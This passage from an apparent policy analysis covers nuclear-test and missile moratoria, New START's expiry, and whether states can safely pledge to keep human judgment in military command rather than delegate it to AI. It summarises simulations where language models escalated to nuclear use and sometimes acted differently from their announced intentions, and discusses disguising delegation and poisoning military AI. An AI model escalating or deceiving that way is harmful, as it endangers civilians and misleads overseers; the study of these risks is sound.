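Russia also had reasons to end its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles that had little to do with the American deployments it cited. Three days before the announcement, Putin said that Russia had begun serial production of the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile that it had already fired at Ukraine. A week later, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that Russia had kept developing such missiles because the moratorium covered only deployment, and that it now had a substantial arsenal, as Reuters (2025) reported. He also said that Moscow had to use such methods to cool "overheated heads" in NATO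 capitals, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium* (2025). Russia therefore declared its condition met when it had new missiles to deploy, but this does not prove that its stated reason was false, because American deployments were growing.

### Nuclear testing "on an equal basis"

In 1992 the US Congress banned American underground nuclear tests after September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date. India and Pakistan both tested openly in May 1998, which indisputably met the condition. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries but kept its moratorium. It responded the same way to each of North Korea's six tests.

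The main international rule on nuclear testing is the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force because nine of the states that must ratify it have not done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia ratified it the following year. In November 2023 Putin signed a law withdrawing that ratification so that Russia's legal position would match that of the United States. Moscow said it would still not test unless the United States did. The imbalance had existed for more than twenty years, so it does not explain the timing of the withdrawal. The most likely explanation is the war in Ukraine. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) notes that some Russian observers had been calling for tests as a warning to the West.

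On 30 October 2025 President Trump said that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The phrase implies that other countries' tests had already met the condition for US testing, but it is unclear which tests he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, observe that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements from senior officials did not clarify whether Trump meant explosions or delivery systems. The United States and other countries already test missiles regularly, so if he meant delivery systems, the order changed nothing. The energy secretary and the head of the agency that would run explosive tests both thought it unfeasible to resume them, according to press reports cited in the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear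 Policy Paper*.

Three months later, on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and preparing larger ones. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that he mentioned Trump's order immediately before making the charge. According to a newspaper account on RSN, *U.S. Accuses China of Secretive Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Agreements Lapse*, he argued that secret Chinese and Russian tests gave Washington reason to take "parallel steps". China called the charge a pretext for American testing.

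The treaty's monitoring network, which already operates provisionally, recorded two tiny seismic events twelve seconds apart that day. The network can detect explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so its head said the data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

DiNanno said that China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground cavity. A 2012 study by the US National Academies estimated that doing this in rock could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 400-ton test would then resemble one of 10 to 20 tons, so the faint signal does not clear China either. An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that inspections become available only when the treaty enters into force.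 The United States and China are both among the states whose failure to ratify the treaty prevents that.

It is also doubtful that the alleged test created the American interest in testing. According to Deep Cuts, officials in Trump's first administration debated resuming tests in 2020 to gain leverage in arms talks. The press reported that debate in May, a month before the alleged explosion, although Washington already had suspicions about earlier Chinese experiments. Batool (2026), in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, argues that such allegations can help normalise a return to testing even if nobody confirms them.

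The threat is not publicly known to have led to a nuclear test so far. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to the NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of its warheads. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that a week later the administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. Both steps would make a future accusation easier to check. But Russia's foreign ministry said in September that American talk of preparing for tests threatened the moratorium, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД прокомментировал заявления США о подготовке к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Russia has promised not to test only as long as the United States doesn't, so an American test based on a mistaken accusation against China would also release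 Russia from its pledge.

### The New START offer

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to respect its limits for a year after it expired if the United States agreed to do the same. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied. In January he said, "If it expires, it expires", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump called for a better one that day.

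The United States never made the promise on which Putin's offer depended, so Moscow could have considered itself no longer bound by the offer. Instead, foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would keep the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. This condition was easier to meet than Putin's, because the United States only had to stay within the limits, without promising to do so.

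It was also harder to check. Inspections under New START had stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile. In July 2026 a Russian envoy, Gennady Gatilov, said Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing warheads but had confirmed it was ready to reload stored ones and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). Such readiness is not a breach under Lavrov's wording, but Russia had ended its missile moratorium over a deployment that, in Europe, was still being prepared, so it might not wait for a breach here either.

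A condition that names one rival leaves out the others. American opponents of New START said it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together, the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. No Russian promise could resolve that objection, because it also concerned China. China had long refused to discuss limits until the other two made deep cuts. Each of the three could therefore say that another had to act first.

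The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They agreed on no limits and, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), set no timetable. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's published statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make cuts first. Eight days earlier, Russia and its allies had formally expressed regret that nobody had put Putin's proposal to keep the New START status quo into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

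### Two promises without a trigger

In June 1982 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, promised in a message to the UN that his country would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. The promise took effect immediately and had no conditions, such as a similar promise from the United States. Russia dropped it in November 1993, when it adopted a new military doctrine. It did so because its army had become much weaker than NATO's and the government wanted nuclear weapons to make up the difference.

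Many Western officials had never believed the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first. After Germany reunified, its government examined East German military records and found Warsaw Pact exercises from the 1980s in which the eastern side used nuclear weapons early, in some cases first. Exercises are not war plans, and some of the scenarios assumed that NATO was about to strike, but they gave outsiders little reason to think that the promise had changed how Soviet officers expected to fight. A promise not to use a weapon first also produces no evidence in peacetime that a state is keeping it, and neither would a promise to keep human judgment in wartime command.

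The American promise of April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles has fared better. By the end of 2023, 37 states including the United States had made the commitment, and the United States is not publicly known to have withdrawn. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling on all states to do the same. Russia and China were among the nine that voted against it, and India abstained. These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed satellites in such tests, so almost all the states that made the promise had no such tests to give up. Russia and China objected that the promise restricted tests but left countries free to build and deploy the weapons.

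<br>

The United States gives up little by keeping its pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests, even if its rivals do not do the same. Debris from a destroyed satellite endangers every country's spacecraft, and the United States has more of them than any other country. It can also continue testing interceptors against other targets. A violation would be hard to hide because radars around the world track the debris.

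An earlier American restraint on anti-satellite missiles was conditional. In December 1985, three months after the Air Force shot down an old satellite, Congress barred further tests of the missile it had used against objects in space until the president certified that the Soviet Union had conducted such a test. The Soviet Union conducted no such test, and the Air Force cancelled the missile in 1988. A conditional pledge can therefore hold when everybody can see the event that triggers it and the executive must certify that event to another branch of government.

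### Who decides that the trigger has occurred

The table compares the conditional cases.

| Restraint | What would release the state | Did it happen? | Who decided | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | American tests | Yes, publicly | Moscow | Waited until 1987, then tested |
| US anti-satellite test ban, 1985 | A Soviet test against an object in space | No | The president, certifying to Congress | Kept the ban |
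| US nuclear test ban, 1992 | A foreign nuclear test | Yes, publicly, in 1998 | Nobody needed to | Did not test |
| Russian missile moratorium, 2019 | American missiles in a region | Arguably in Asia, not in Europe | Moscow | Ended it everywhere |
| US testing "on an equal basis", 2025 | Other countries' tests, of an unstated kind | Disputed | Washington | Threatened to test |
| Russian limits after New START, 2026 | American forces above the limits | Not shown publicly | Moscow | Said in February that it was complying |

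In these cases, states tended to keep their pledges when the trigger had plainly been met and to leave, or threaten to leave, when the evidence was doubtful. Gorbachev kept his moratorium through more than twenty American tests, and the United States kept its own after India and Pakistan tested. Russia left its missile moratorium with only a partial case that its trigger had been met, and the United States threatened to resume testing before naming the test it was responding to. Half a dozen cases are too few to establish a rule, but in each of them the government's own wishes explain its choice better than the trigger does.

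This is to be expected when the state that wants to be released from a pledge also judges whether the condition for release has been met. It can rely on secret intelligence that others cannot examine, choose when to announce a finding, and stretch the pledge's wording, as Russia did with "deployed". An honest government faces a milder form of the same problem, because officials who already want to test will be more easily convinced by an ambiguous tremor. The false alarms in the worked game were random, but in practice they are probably more common when a government hopes to be released.

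Asia Times (2026) summarises an argument by the analyst Doreen Horschig that linking policy to others' alleged violations weakens the taboo on testing and encourages other states to respond in turn. An accused state can lose the benefit of a rival's restraint even if it has committed no violation, so it has less reason to hold back.

Letting an outside body judge a rival's conduct would only partly help. Even if the test-ban treaty were in force, an on-site inspection would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of its executive council, and states might vote with their allies. An impartial judge can also fail to reach a verdict, as NORSAR did with far better instruments than anyone has for observing a foreign headquarters. A pledge would therefore have to specify whether the state remains bound when there is doubt. None of the conditional promises in the table did so, and each government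 decided for itself.

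## Whether a rival can exploit an unconditional pledge

A government can avoid having to judge what happens in a foreign headquarters by making its pledge unconditional. But its rival then knows that it can hand its own command decisions to AI without releasing the government from its promise. Policymakers may resist limiting their own military AI because they fear losing a strategic advantage, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. For a rival to plan on exploiting an unconditional pledge, five things must be true:

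1. Delegating command to AI gives a usable advantage.
2. The pledging state would keep its word while losing.
3. The rival believes this.
4. The advantage would arrive before the pledging state could change course.
5. Nothing short of delegation would offset it.

### What delegation adds to AI advice

A state that has pledged to keep human judgment can still use AI to find targets and draft plans. It therefore keeps the planning speed seen in the Air Force's DASH experiments, though Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all the AI plans in the second experiment would have worked. Delegating the decision to AI as well would save only the time a person would spend weighing the plan.

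Suppose a theatre commander wants to strike launchers that will be gone in twelve minutes, and software plans the strike in one. If the aircraft need eight minutes to arrive, she has three minutes to review the plan. If they need eleven, she has none, and only a headquarters that has delegated the decision to the software will hit the launchers. If they need fifteen, no headquarters will. Delegation therefore helps only with targets that stay exposed long enough for a strike but not for a review as well.

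The number of decisions matters as well as the time for each. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites a press report that by 2024 the goal for the Maven system was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each person, which implies a team of 20. If each decision took ten minutes, the same goal would require 167 people, which a large military could staff. But a theatre has only one commander, so a government can't speed up decisions about the whole campaign by adding people to make them.

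The Iran war offers the best recent evidence on what speed achieves. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. AI also cut the time it took to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The faster warnings must have saved lives, but passing on a warning is not a command decision, so a pledge on human judgment would not slow it down.

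Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in under forty days. But O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers almost nine months after the war began. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

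This evidence is limited because Iran was much weaker than the United States. In a war between equals, destroying the enemy's air defences an hour sooner might matter far more. American officers also formally approved the strikes, so the war did not test full delegation.

Hasty approval can also do harm. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. Küsters and Conradie argue that the strike was not urgent enough to rule out a proper review. If so, using human judgment there would have put the United States at little disadvantage.

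### AI judgment in simulated crises

A rival that delegates military decisions to AI also has to bear the consequences of those decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

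Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to that level. No model made even a minimal concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

A state that delegated its crisis decisions to these models might therefore get a nuclear war instead of an advantage. But Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison. Every game also ended with a winner, which may have encouraged risks that a real leader would avoid. Newer models have since replaced all three.

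A pledge on human judgment limits only who makes the decision, not how much force they can use. An officer can weigh a plan for ten minutes and then order a harsher attack than the software proposed. One result that seems to support the exploitation argument involved restraint in the use of force instead. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, even though it had the stronger nuclear forces. Its opponents escalated because they predicted from its signals that it would hold back.

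AI models can also give inconsistent answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. When asked the same question five times, they gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers shuffled the options and used a setting that allows answers to vary, so a military could probably get more consistent results. Even so, a government that delegated to such a model would find it hard to know in advance what the model would decide.

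The models are also weaker where a commander most needs them. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of the 2026 Middle East war, giving them only information available at the time. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politically ambiguous situations with many actors. In the commander's plan, that would make them better at choosing refuelling points than at predicting whether jamming a neutral country's radar would bring that country into the war.

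### Where speed matters most

Missile defence is the clearest case for delegation. A missile skimming the sea at just under the speed of sound appears over a ship's horizon roughly 30 kilometres away and arrives about 100 seconds later. If a pledge required an officer to weigh each interception, an enemy could overwhelm the ship by firing many missiles at once.

Both automated systems and people under pressure make fatal mistakes in air defense. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, operating largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

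Speed matters much less for nuclear launch. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a president only minutes to decide, but a state with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later. A rival that launched a few minutes faster would still face that retaliation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that AI more powerful than today's could give one country lasting dominance only if it reduced the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would be technically very demanding.

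A better argument for automating nuclear launch is that it could make a threat to retaliate more believable, because killing a country's leaders would not prevent the response. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that automated threats may have this advantage. But this would help a rival deter an attack more than carry one out.

Governments don't seem to think they urgently need automated launch. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, according to Jensen and colleagues. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is giving less attention to AI in nuclear operations than to AI for planning and intelligence.

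Operational command falls between these two. Some opportunities last only minutes, but commanders can usually take an hour to decide whether to open a second front or widen a war. How much a rival gains by delegating depends on how much brief opportunities affect the war's outcome.

### If AI becomes the better commander

So far the main advantage of delegation has been speed. If AI judgment became clearly better than a commander's, she could also make things worse by rejecting good plans, however much time she had. This is a realistic possibility, since Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one AI tool in the third DASH experiment already made fewer errors than the human planners.

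Whether her review is still worth having depends on how bad the worst mistakes are. Suppose approving a bad plan does 20 times as much harm as refusing a good one, perhaps because bad plans can bring another country into the war. She should then refuse any plan with more than a 1 in 21 chance of being bad. As the AI improves, fewer of her doubts will justify a refusal. If 3% of the AI's plans are bad, a warning sign has to be only about 1.6 times as common in bad plans as in good ones to justify refusing. If only one plan in 1,000 is bad, the sign has to be about 50 times as common.

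It would be hard to know when AI had reached that standard, because major wars are rare and AI performance can fall sharply in conditions that differ from its training. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An enemy would try to create unfamiliar conditions. Still, if AI proved better across many kinds of conflict, including at judging whether a strike would widen the war, a pledge to keep human judgment in operational command would be a real military disadvantage. Lacey (2026) argues in *Humanity's Last Order* that AI could also make warfare too fast for human thought. The commander's main contribution would then be to set her intent beforehand, which counts as delegation if she no longer weighs the plans that follow.

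### Whether the pledge would hold in defeat

A government might keep its pledge while losing because a statute requires it, because its officers believe in it, or because it doubts that delegation would help. But a rival has little historical reason to count on this. Few states in Morrow's study held back under heavy provocation, and Ukraine suspended the Mine Ban Treaty during a war. Leaders and their aims also change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem.

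A pledge that looks breakable is hard to exploit, because a rival that gains an advantage by delegating decisions to machines might soon face an enemy that has done the same. But it also reassures the rival less in peacetime. If the rival expects the government to abandon human judgment as soon as fighting starts, it has a reason to prepare to delegate first.

Reassurance and exploitation depend on slightly different beliefs, however. To be reassured, a rival must believe that the government will not delegate first, but to exploit the pledge, it must believe that the government will not delegate even after the rival has done so and started winning. A rival could reasonably believe the first and doubt the second. The pledge would then offer some reassurance without being easy to exploit, though in practice the rival would be treating it as conditional.

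Patell and Guest study how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They argue that such a promise can work even if rivals still have some doubts, as long as it makes them confident enough not to start a war to prevent the threat.

Payne's games show the risk of relying on an opponent's restraint. GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Twice, Gemini cited its opponent's past restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. But a rival planning to exploit a pledge would similarly be betting that a previously restrained government would stay restrained when it was about to lose.

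Küsters and Conradie describe the opposite danger, that a promise of restraint is "cheap talk" if rivals cannot verify it. It then burdens the state that keeps it without giving others any reason to change their behaviour. This is a serious reason to doubt that a pledge would reassure rivals much. But a rival that can't tell whether foreign officers actually weigh their plans also can't count on the delay this would cause. If it delegated judgment to machines for its own reasons, it might still benefit from the other side's slower decisions, but it would be rash to start a war that depended on them.

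### How fast a state could change course

Software can change quickly. In one U.S. Air Force experiment, the AI tools were about as accurate as people after two weeks of development. A single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, according to the Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*.

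People can also adopt new tools quickly, especially in war. The Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, gained 1.5 million users within about six months (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). The head of US Air Force special operations said that "necessity had been the mother of invention" when his command began using available AI tools in combat (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*).

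Leaders can use an AI tool without trusting it with a campaign. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that leaders will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. Those changes could take months or years, and a government that waited for all of them might lose first.

How long a state takes to switch to delegating decisions to AI depends largely on how much its headquarters already uses AI. If AI already drafts plans that officers review, delegation requires little more than an order to stop reviewing them. If officers plan everything by hand, the government would have to buy software, connect it to sensors and train people in the middle of a war. An unconditional pledge that allows AI advice is therefore much harder to exploit than one that bans AI from the headquarters.

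A state can give up human judgment in military command quickly, but restoring it is harder. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice and that deferring to AI erodes it. After years of delegation, a state may have no officers able to take over if the AI fails. This is a reason not to delegate early just because a rival might.

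The danger is that a war could be decided before a government can change its pledge. A surprise attack on the scale of the first day of the Iran war, but against an equally strong military, might destroy enough aircraft and radars to settle the outcome while ministers were still discussing the pledge. In a war lasting months, like those in Ukraine and Iran, they would have time to reconsider.

### Other ways to offset the advantage

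A government can often recover the time that human judgment takes. If better sensors detect a rival's launchers five minutes earlier, the commander can spend those five minutes on the plan and strike at the same moment as before. The rival can buy better sensors too, but that does not reduce the commander's extra time, which depends on how long the rival's launchers are exposed.

If the danger is that the enemy will strike first, the government can reduce the advantage of speed by spreading its aircraft across more airfields, putting them in hardened shelters, moving them often and using decoys. A rival that delegates decisions to machines will then find targets faster but destroy less with each strike. People can also decide faster without giving up the decision. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people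 and machines in another Air Force experiment.

The pledging state can also exploit its rival's reliance on AI. Küsters and Conradie describe how an enemy could corrupt an AI system's training data or deceive its sensors, producing assessments that look accurate but are not. A headquarters where nobody checks the AI's plans is especially vulnerable. A system acting on its own might fire dozens of missiles at fake launchers that would make an experienced officer suspicious.

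Sanctions work more slowly, and any imposed after an attack would come too late to save the aircraft lost in it. Limits on exports of advanced chips could restrict a rival's ability to build the most capable AI, and Küsters and Conradie note that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can examine software. But smuggling weakens such limits, and smaller models trained to imitate large ones need fewer chips.

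The United States gave up retaliation with gas because it could hurt an attacker in other ways, and much of that reasoning applies here. But a military that is too slow may lose the forces it would use to hit back, so these measures need to be in place before the war. They also cost money, and a pledge made without paying for them is easier for a rival to exploit.

### Cheating on a conditional pledge

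A rival can also exploit a conditional pledge by secretly delegating military judgment to machines. The other side would not know that the condition for ending its pledge had been met, so its people would keep weighing every plan, as they would under an unconditional pledge.

Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Küsters and Conradie point out that two systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently depending on their training. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, some weapons can switch between human approval and AI control from one mission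 to the next.

Suspicion can also set off the trigger when nobody has cheated. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has delegated, and then sees orders going out within a minute of new information. If this happens 80% of the time in headquarters that have delegated and 20% of the time in those with well-prepared officers, the chance that the rival has delegated rises only to 31%. A government that treated such evidence as proof would be wrong about seven times in ten, and would still miss a fifth of actual delegations.

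As long as speed is the main benefit of delegating decisions to AI, a rival that secretly broke its pledge and used that speed fully would give itself away, or at least raise suspicion. To stay hidden, it would have to send orders at a human pace, losing much of the benefit, and trust its staff not to reveal the secret. This protection is weaker once a war starts, when the rival may no longer care about being caught. It would also weaken if AI judgment became better than a commander's, because a rival could then delegate every decision, wait a plausible ten minutes before issuing each order, and still benefit.

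### Which premises hold at each level

The table assumes that the pledging state allows AI advice and has a nuclear force that could survive a first strike.

| | Nuclear launch | Operational command | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation gives a usable advantage | No | Sometimes, when opportunities last only minutes; more often if AI judgment becomes better | Yes |
| The state would keep its word while losing | Probably, since delegating would not help it | Doubtful | For the first attack, because it would have no time to do otherwise |
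| The rival believes this | Probably | Only in part | For the first attack |
| The advantage arrives before the state can change course | No | Only in a surprise attack or very short war | Yes |
| Nothing short of delegation offsets it | No | Seldom, if the state has prepared | Largely true |
| A rival could cheat unseen on a conditional pledge | Perhaps, but for little gain | Yes, especially through routine approval | Yes, by switching modes |

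A state can therefore promise unconditionally to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch without giving its rival much to exploit. It should leave the interception of incoming missiles out of such a promise, because all five premises hold there, at least for the first attack.

In operational command, a rival can exploit an unconditional pledge mainly if it has good software, attacks by surprise and expects to win within days. This case is narrow, but it is the war that many defence ministries fear most. A conditional pledge would give little extra protection unless the government discovered before the attack that the rival had delegated command decisions to software. If the government learned this only from the speed of the attack, the commander would begin the war in the same position under either pledge.

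## Keeping the option to delegate: hedging under both kinds of pledge

Both kinds of pledge give states a reason to hedge, which means keeping the forbidden option ready for use while the pledge is in force. If a government learns of its rival's delegation only when the missiles arrive, it may want to delegate at once, and it can do so only if it has prepared.

### Why each kind of pledge leads to preparation

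A state that threatens to delegate in return needs the means to do it. It must have software that can issue orders, tests showing that the software works when no officer checks it, and staff who have practised running a headquarters that way. A defence minister who admitted to having none of this would encourage the rival to delegate first. States kept chemical stockpiles during the Cold War for the same reason.

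However, the state doesn't need to have the system when it makes the promise. Suppose that, in the game where a side gains by delegating alone, the state detects its rival's delegation immediately but needs several periods to build its own system. The rival gains 1 in each of those periods and loses 2 in every later one. At a weight of 0.9, the threat deters the rival even if building takes ten periods, which could be several years. At 0.5, it deters only if the response comes in the very next period, and below 1/3 no response is quick enough. A state with good engineers and no delegated system can therefore deter a patient rival in peacetime, provided it can survive the wait, but not a rival that is planning a short war.

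An unconditional pledge contains no threat to delegate, so the state can keep it without owning a system to delegate to. But planners will still worry that the rival is cheating, or that their own ministers will drop the promise during a losing war and demand a system that nobody has built. The officer responsible for the first week of fighting therefore has reason to want such a system, whatever the terms of the pledge.

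The two pledges differ in how openly a state can prepare to delegate. Under a conditional pledge, a ministry can ask the legislature for money to make its threat to delegate credible. Under an unconditional one, the same request suggests that the ministry doesn't expect to keep its word, so officials are likely to describe the work as something else. The work doesn't breach the pledge unless the text also bans preparation, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

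### A change of settings or of habit

Keeping the option to use gas required factories, bunkers and crews, but a headquarters that uses AI for advice already has most of what it would need to let the AI make decisions. The last step may be to change a single permission in the software. Similarly, Just Security observed that the Altius drone waits for an operator's consent only because people choose to run it that way.

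Habit can produce the same change even if nobody alters the settings. Each time the theatre commander approves a plan without reading it, her staff get a little more practice at working without her judgment. A ministry can therefore end up able to delegate even though nobody decided to hedge.

Outsiders would struggle to see either change. In Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a set of essays by members of an unofficial US–China dialogue, the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl describes a "double-distinguishability problem": AI software with military uses is likely to sit in civilian networks as well as military ones, and it is very hard to tell which military platforms contain AI. An inspector who solved both problems would still have to find out whether anyone was reading the plans.

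But a hedge that takes so little effort may not work, because a planning tool's good record may be partly due to the officers who correct it. Suppose that 3% of its plans are bad and that officers catch two-thirds of those. The headquarters would see only 1% of its plans fail, but 3% would fail if it switched off the review. A careful military would want to run exercises without review before relying on such a system, and a rival is more likely to notice large exercises than any other part of a hedge. Kahl suggests that the United States and China notify each other of AI-enabled exercises in peacetime and report afterwards on what they learned about safety.

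Domestic rules could also make the switch slower or more visible. The House version of the American defence bill would require guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influences" operational decisions on force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover planning software even while it only advises. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* argued for hardcoding human control because better definitions would not be enough. A government could still remove a built-in requirement for human consent, but it would have to rewrite and retest the software rather than change a setting.

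### China's distinction between use and development

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation to the UN talks in Geneva said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover only their use. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, records that when campaigners asked what this meant, the delegation replied that it did not support banning development or production. The same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

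A treaty on these terms would let every member build the weapon and hold it ready, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas. China's position on development later shifted slightly. In its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), China asked countries to show more "self-restraint" in research, but it proposed prohibiting only weapons that combine five extreme traits and warned that general prohibitions may undermine legitimate defence. The paper's model is the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans their use and transfer but not their development. China's *Working paper* (2025) discusses balancing military needs with humanitarian concerns and does not mention a ban, but it covers conventional weapons in general, so the omission may mean little.

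These texts and the air force's contest are on record, but China's motive has to be inferred. Lawfare sees an "apparent preference for optionality", partly because a Chinese paper of December 2016 supported a binding protocol while the one issued days before the 2018 announcement did not. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, argues that China defined the banned weapons so narrowly that the definition leaves out those most militaries, including its own, are developing. That reading seems right, though a government might also leave development out of a ban because nobody could verify compliance.

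There is even less evidence about command. Kania notes that China's 2017 national AI plan called for using AI in "command decisionmaking", but a system that only advises commanders would satisfy that goal. In 2020 she found no direct evidence that the Chinese military had fielded a weapon that fully met its own definition of an "AI weapon", though she cautioned that its capabilities very likely exceeded what public sources show. A rival's planners could interpret this record as either a hedge or ordinary modernisation.

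### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, almost four weeks after the deadline for revising Directive 3000.09, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Its stated purpose is to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the American forces (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command, and the military departments are creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November requests a nominee to lead the command by 7 January 2027 and states that the defence secretary can hand over authorities he already has if Congress passes no legislation.

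As reported, neither the announcement nor the memo proposes letting AI make command decisions. The memo refers to cheap unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do. The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar robotics command in June, Liang reported, in the same bill that would tighten the rules on human judgment, so one can support both the command and the rules.

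Seeing the command as a hedge requires an inference. A force with far more drones than pilots will want the drones to do more on their own, and the specialists and doctrine that the command produces would make any later move to delegation faster. This inference is plausible for weapon release but weaker for a theatre headquarters, where the decisions and software are different. The timing also invites suspicion, because the Pentagon has still not published the revised rule. In June, Gallego asked about safeguards if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it will do either until they see the text.

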